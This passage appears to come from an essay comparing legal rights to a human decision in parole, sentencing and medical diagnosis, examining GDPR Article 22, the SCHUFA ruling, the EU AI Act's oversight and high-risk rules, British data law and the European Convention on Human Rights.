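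*Loomis* doesn't help Alexander, because it is a Wisconsin ruling about sentencing, and the US Constitution gives prisoners no general right to parole. Huq saw American criminal justice law moving towards a right to a human decision but found that no jurisdiction had defined one precisely. In 2022 the White House proposed letting people opt out of automated systems in favour of a human "where appropriate", but the proposal was never binding.

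In medicine, the strictest American requirement concerns who may prescribe. Under federal law, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer it, and states give those licenses to people. Utah had to waive its licensing rules for the Doctronic pilot. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would let an AI system count as a practitioner if a state authorised it and the federal drug regulator had approved it. Legislators wrote the licensing rules when only people could prescribe, so they require a human for a repeat prescription of acne cream as much as for a first prescription of a blood thinner. American law therefore requires a human even for renewals, where the moral case for one is weak, yet Louisiana can deny a prisoner a parole hearing without a human making the decision.

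### Article 22 and decisions that follow a score

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, contains the best-known right to a human decision. Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must let people obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a bank that refuses loans automatically through its website but lets customers call and ask a person to reconsider. *Explainable AI Isn't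 Enough!* (2026) repeats an earlier criticism that the regulation gives little detail about the right to contest.

A bank might avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer proposes. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had given a woman a credit score, and a lender that relied on it refused her a loan. The agency said the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this can be true even if the lender's employee has full authority to decide otherwise.

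The ruling fits the moral arguments better than a rule that only requires a human's signature, but it is hard to apply. Suppose a program and a careful radiologist would each clear about 970 of the same 1,000 scans. Their decisions will match nearly every time, whether she reads the scans or just signs the program's results. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* concludes that it is almost impossible for outsiders to prove that a human really made a decision. An experiment could provide some evidence. In the Wisconsin bail trial, the judge agreed with the tool's recommendation only slightly more often when she saw it, so she evidently wasn't relying on it heavily.

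Article 22 restricts the use of health data in automated decisions, though it doesn't distinguish between decisions about liberty and decisions about health. An organisation that relies on one of the exceptions may not base an automated decision on health data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Taken literally, this makes it harder to automate a decision based on a mammogram than one based on an address. The purpose is to protect private information, so the rule doesn't show that European legislators thought human judgment was more necessary in medicine than in lending.

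### The separate rule for criminal justice

Police, prosecutors, prisons and criminal courts in the EU come under a different law, the Law Enforcement Directive. Its Article 11 requires member states to ban solely automated decisions that have an *adverse* legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and gives the person at least a right to human intervention.

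Green treats this rule as a counterpart to Article 22, but two differences matter morally. The word "adverse" makes it easier to let a machine release someone than detain him, which fits the earlier conclusion that refusals need a human more than approvals do. The directive also makes no exception for consent, so a prisoner can't lose his protection by agreeing to a quick decision from a program, and whether he agreed freely doesn't matter. But a legislature can still authorise the program. A country could copy much of Louisiana's parole rule if it let prisoners ask for a human to intervene, and the directive doesn't specify how thorough that human must be.

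### Two routes to "high-risk"

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. SpringLex's text of the annex includes AI that helps a judicial authority research facts and law or apply the law to the facts. Medical software usually qualifies as high-risk because product safety law requires it to undergo an independent safety assessment, as is the case for most diagnostic programs. Annex III also lists a few medical uses, such as emergency triage and deciding who is eligible for public health care.

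Under both routes, the test is how much the tool can influence the result, not whether someone could lose their liberty. A tool that helps a judge divide a £400 deposit is on the same list as one that helps her choose a sentence. Under Article 6(3), a listed system isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it doesn't materially influence the decision. The European Commission's guidance describes a tool that finds patterns of reasoning in earlier rulings and proposes text for a new one. The Commission treats the whole tool as high-risk because its combined output may influence the outcome, even if its parts might look harmless separately.

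Article 14 imposes the same requirement on courts and hospitals. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Their employer must give them the competence, training, authority and support they need. A person could have all these abilities without deciding each case, so a hospital could arguably comply by having a radiologist supervise the program without reading every scan.

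The main difference for courts is in Recital 61, which states that in judging "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". The Act has no similar statement about diagnosis. Tasioulas would welcome this contrast, although it depends on whether a judge is deciding rather than on whether liberty or health is at stake, and the recital also covers civil disputes. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but don't impose duties themselves.

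Defendants and patients also differ in their right to an explanation. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes, it applies only to uses listed in Annex III. A defendant could therefore use it if a high-risk tool had informed his sentence, but a woman whose mammogram a program had misread could not, because that program is high-risk under product law rather than Annex III. This fits the argument that explanations matter to patients mainly as a means to accuracy, but matter to defendants for other reasons as well.

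The Act requires more than one human only for biometric identification, such as a face match. Under *Article 14*, at least two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can exempt the police, border control and asylum authorities. The exemption covers the settings in which a false match is most likely to deprive someone of their liberty.

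Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Duties for Annex III systems, including those for courts, now start on 2 December 2027, and duties for medical devices on 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 before December 2027, since it relies on the postponed definition of high-risk.

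Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban doesn't cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. The Act has no equivalent ban on predicting illness. Of all its rules, the ban on crime prediction best reflects the complaint that people shouldn't be suspected because of what similar people have done.

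### Meaningful involvement in British law

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose rules on automated decisions took full effect on 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. An organisation may now automate most decisions that significantly affect people, as long as it informs them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

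In principle, the new test would rule out the clerk who signs every refusal. But the Act doesn't define "meaningful". It only requires whoever applies the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which is roughly the use of software to evaluate or predict things about a person. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that certain kinds of involvement are or aren't meaningful. They could use this power to require enough time for each file, or to count a glance at the file as meaningful involvement.

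Health data is again the exception. An organisation may not use it to make a significant decision about someone by machine alone unless that person explicitly consents or the decision meets strict conditions about law or contract and the public interest. If clearing a mammogram counts as a significant decision, a hospital would probably need each woman's explicit consent, or a law that allowed it, to do so without a radiologist. A police force whose risk score used only age and past convictions would need neither, although it would have to provide the safeguards. On this point British law is stricter about the mammogram than about the risk score, the reverse of what Tasioulas's comparison suggests.

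The police can also suspend the safeguards, for instance to avoid prejudicing an investigation, if a human reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. That human may catch a mistake, but the person affected may not know there was anything to dispute, and so may not get a chance to be heard.

The standard is lower still for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would apparently fall outside that definition if an officer could have intervened, even if the officer never looked at the file.

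None of this gives defendants in England a right to a human judge. They currently rely on Birss's position statement, which the judiciary can revise, and on the European Convention on Human Rights.

### Can a machine be a tribunal?

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles everyone to a fair hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law". It applies to criminal charges and to disputes over civil rights, so it protects someone suing over a deposit as well as someone facing prison. A diagnosis doesn't decide a charge or dispute, so Article 6 doesn't normally apply to it.

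Vos thinks a machine probably can't be such a tribunal, although he sees both sides. He argues first that its programming and training dictate its responses. He concedes that upbringing and education shape judges too, so he relies more on machines' lack of emotion and empathy. But the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has usually judged independence by other criteria, such as how judges are appointed and whether they are protected from outside pressure. A program that a ministry could update the night before a trial would fail on that ground, even if it had emotions. This objection is strong, but engineers and legislators might be able to meet it, for example by freezing the program's code and giving control of it to an independent body.

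Vos also suggests that if a machine can't be a tribunal, every decision that machine learning informs might breach Article 6. That seems too broad, because judges have always relied on expert witnesses who aren't tribunals, and the hearing is still theirs if they weigh the evidence themselves.

Farooqui argues in *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* that Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights already implies a right to a human judge, and that states should make this right explicit. The European Court of Human Rights has not yet had to decide the question, but Farooqui thinks a machine would struggle to meet the court's requirement that judges genuinely consider the parties' arguments. He cites Margaret Satterthwaite, the United Nations expert on judicial independence, for the view that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal "requires access to a human judge".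 Her reports are influential, but courts don't have to follow them.

"Access" could mean that a human decides the case at the start or only on appeal. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in the 1980s that an administrative authority may impose a fine for a minor traffic offence if the driver can then take the case to a proper court. By that reasoning, a country could probably let a program issue speeding fines, and perhaps decide small claims, if a human judge could hear the whole case afresh.

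The Convention's rules on detention follow the moral distinctions more closely than most modern AI laws do. Under Article 5, the police must promptly bring a person they have arrested on suspicion of a crime before a judge, whether or not he asks. A person in compulsory quarantine doesn't get a hearing automatically, but she can ask a court to decide quickly whether her detention is lawful. Except in an emergency, a state needs objective medical expertise before it detains a psychiatric patient, who can also go to court. So Nadia gets an individual medical assessment in advance, while the man in London whom Israel told to quarantine would get a review on request. This difference roughly matches the earlier comparison of their cases. The drafters of the Convention assumed in 1950 that doctors and judges were people, and the Strasbourg court has not ruled on whether a program could supply the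 medical expertise.

### Three forms of the right

*The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, reports that governments with authority over most of the world's population have endorsed some version of this right. They include the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay. Many of the endorsements are in unenforceable ethics guidelines. The paper distinguishes three forms of the right, which differ most in what happens to people who make no request.

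| Form of the right | Example | If the decision-subject does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Contest the decision before a human | Britain's safeguards for automated decisions | The machine's decision stands |
| Opt out in favour of a human | The White House's 2022 proposal | The machine decides |
| Exclude machines from the decision | California's rule on insurance refusals | A human decides |

A right to contest suits someone complaining of a factual error, like Catherine Taylor or the people wrongly quarantined in Israel. But as Huq pointed out, the people who use it will tend to be those with money and education. Opting out suits patients who want a radiologist to read their scans, because the choice mainly affects them. If the public has its own interest in a human condemning the crime, neither right is enough for criminal sentences, because both leave the choice to the offender. Only exclusion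 protects that interest, and it also protects people who don't know their rights.

Shany's *From digital rights to international human rights* describes a 2021 Chinese law that lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision and reject it if it significantly affects them. It also cites an African Union treaty, in force since June 2023. The Council of Europe's updated data protection convention, Convention 108+, gives people a right not to be subject to a significant, solely automated decision "without having his or her views taken into consideration". In late 2023 it had 31 of the 38 ratifications it needed. Its wording seems to protect the chance to be heard more than the presence of a human. An automated decision might therefore comply if the machine could genuinely consider what the person told it, and the participants in the robot court experiments would probably have accepted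 that.

### High stakes or human conduct?

Canada's rule for federal agencies is unusual because it grades decisions by their effects. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a human must make the final decision at the two highest of four impact levels. The levels cover effects on rights, health and economic interests, and decisions with longer-lasting, less reversible effects get higher levels. So liberty and health are on the same scale, as Susienka would want, but the emphasis on reversibility fits badly with the transplant case.

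In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds the same pattern in European and American law. Legislators are more likely to require a human when the stakes are higher, even in fields such as health care where she sees significant evidence that automation works. She considers this irrational. The break-even calculation supports her view where errors can be measured, but not for criminal sentencing.

The oldest of these laws, a French statute of 1978, barred judges from using an automated profile of someone's personality as a basis for any decision that assessed that person's behaviour. Officials and companies could use such a profile for similar decisions, but not as the only basis. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, similarly proposes not automating predictions that depend on human agency, such as whether a defendant will reoffend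 or whether a tuberculosis patient will keep taking her medicine.

This line fits the moral arguments better than one between liberty and health. It requires a human to decide in Alexander's and Nadia's cases, and in the tuberculosis patient's if doctors want to confine her because they expect her to stop treatment. It doesn't require one for a mammogram. But people predict one another's conduct badly too, so requiring a human doesn't guarantee a more accurate decision. The line also doesn't cover Paul, who needs the last intensive care bed, because his conduct is irrelevant.

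In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adams-Prassl (2026) concludes that Europe's right to a human decision has secured neither accuracy nor dignity, and argues that laws should support human agency by means other than a human in the loop. Research on human oversight supports him on accuracy. The right may have failed to secure dignity because it requires so little of the human. Under the GDPR, a bank can satisfy a customer's request for human intervention with an employee who has only a few minutes and the same automated score to go on.

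*The right to human decision* warns that human and AI decisions will become even harder to tell apart as people and programs work together. British law partly addresses this for the police. If a force has suspended the usual safeguards for an automated decision and a human later reconsiders it, the force must take into account how far the reviewer relied on profiling. A reviewer who only consulted the same score again would probably fail that test, but one who asked a language model to summarise the file and draft her reply might pass, because it isn't clear that a summary counts as profiling.
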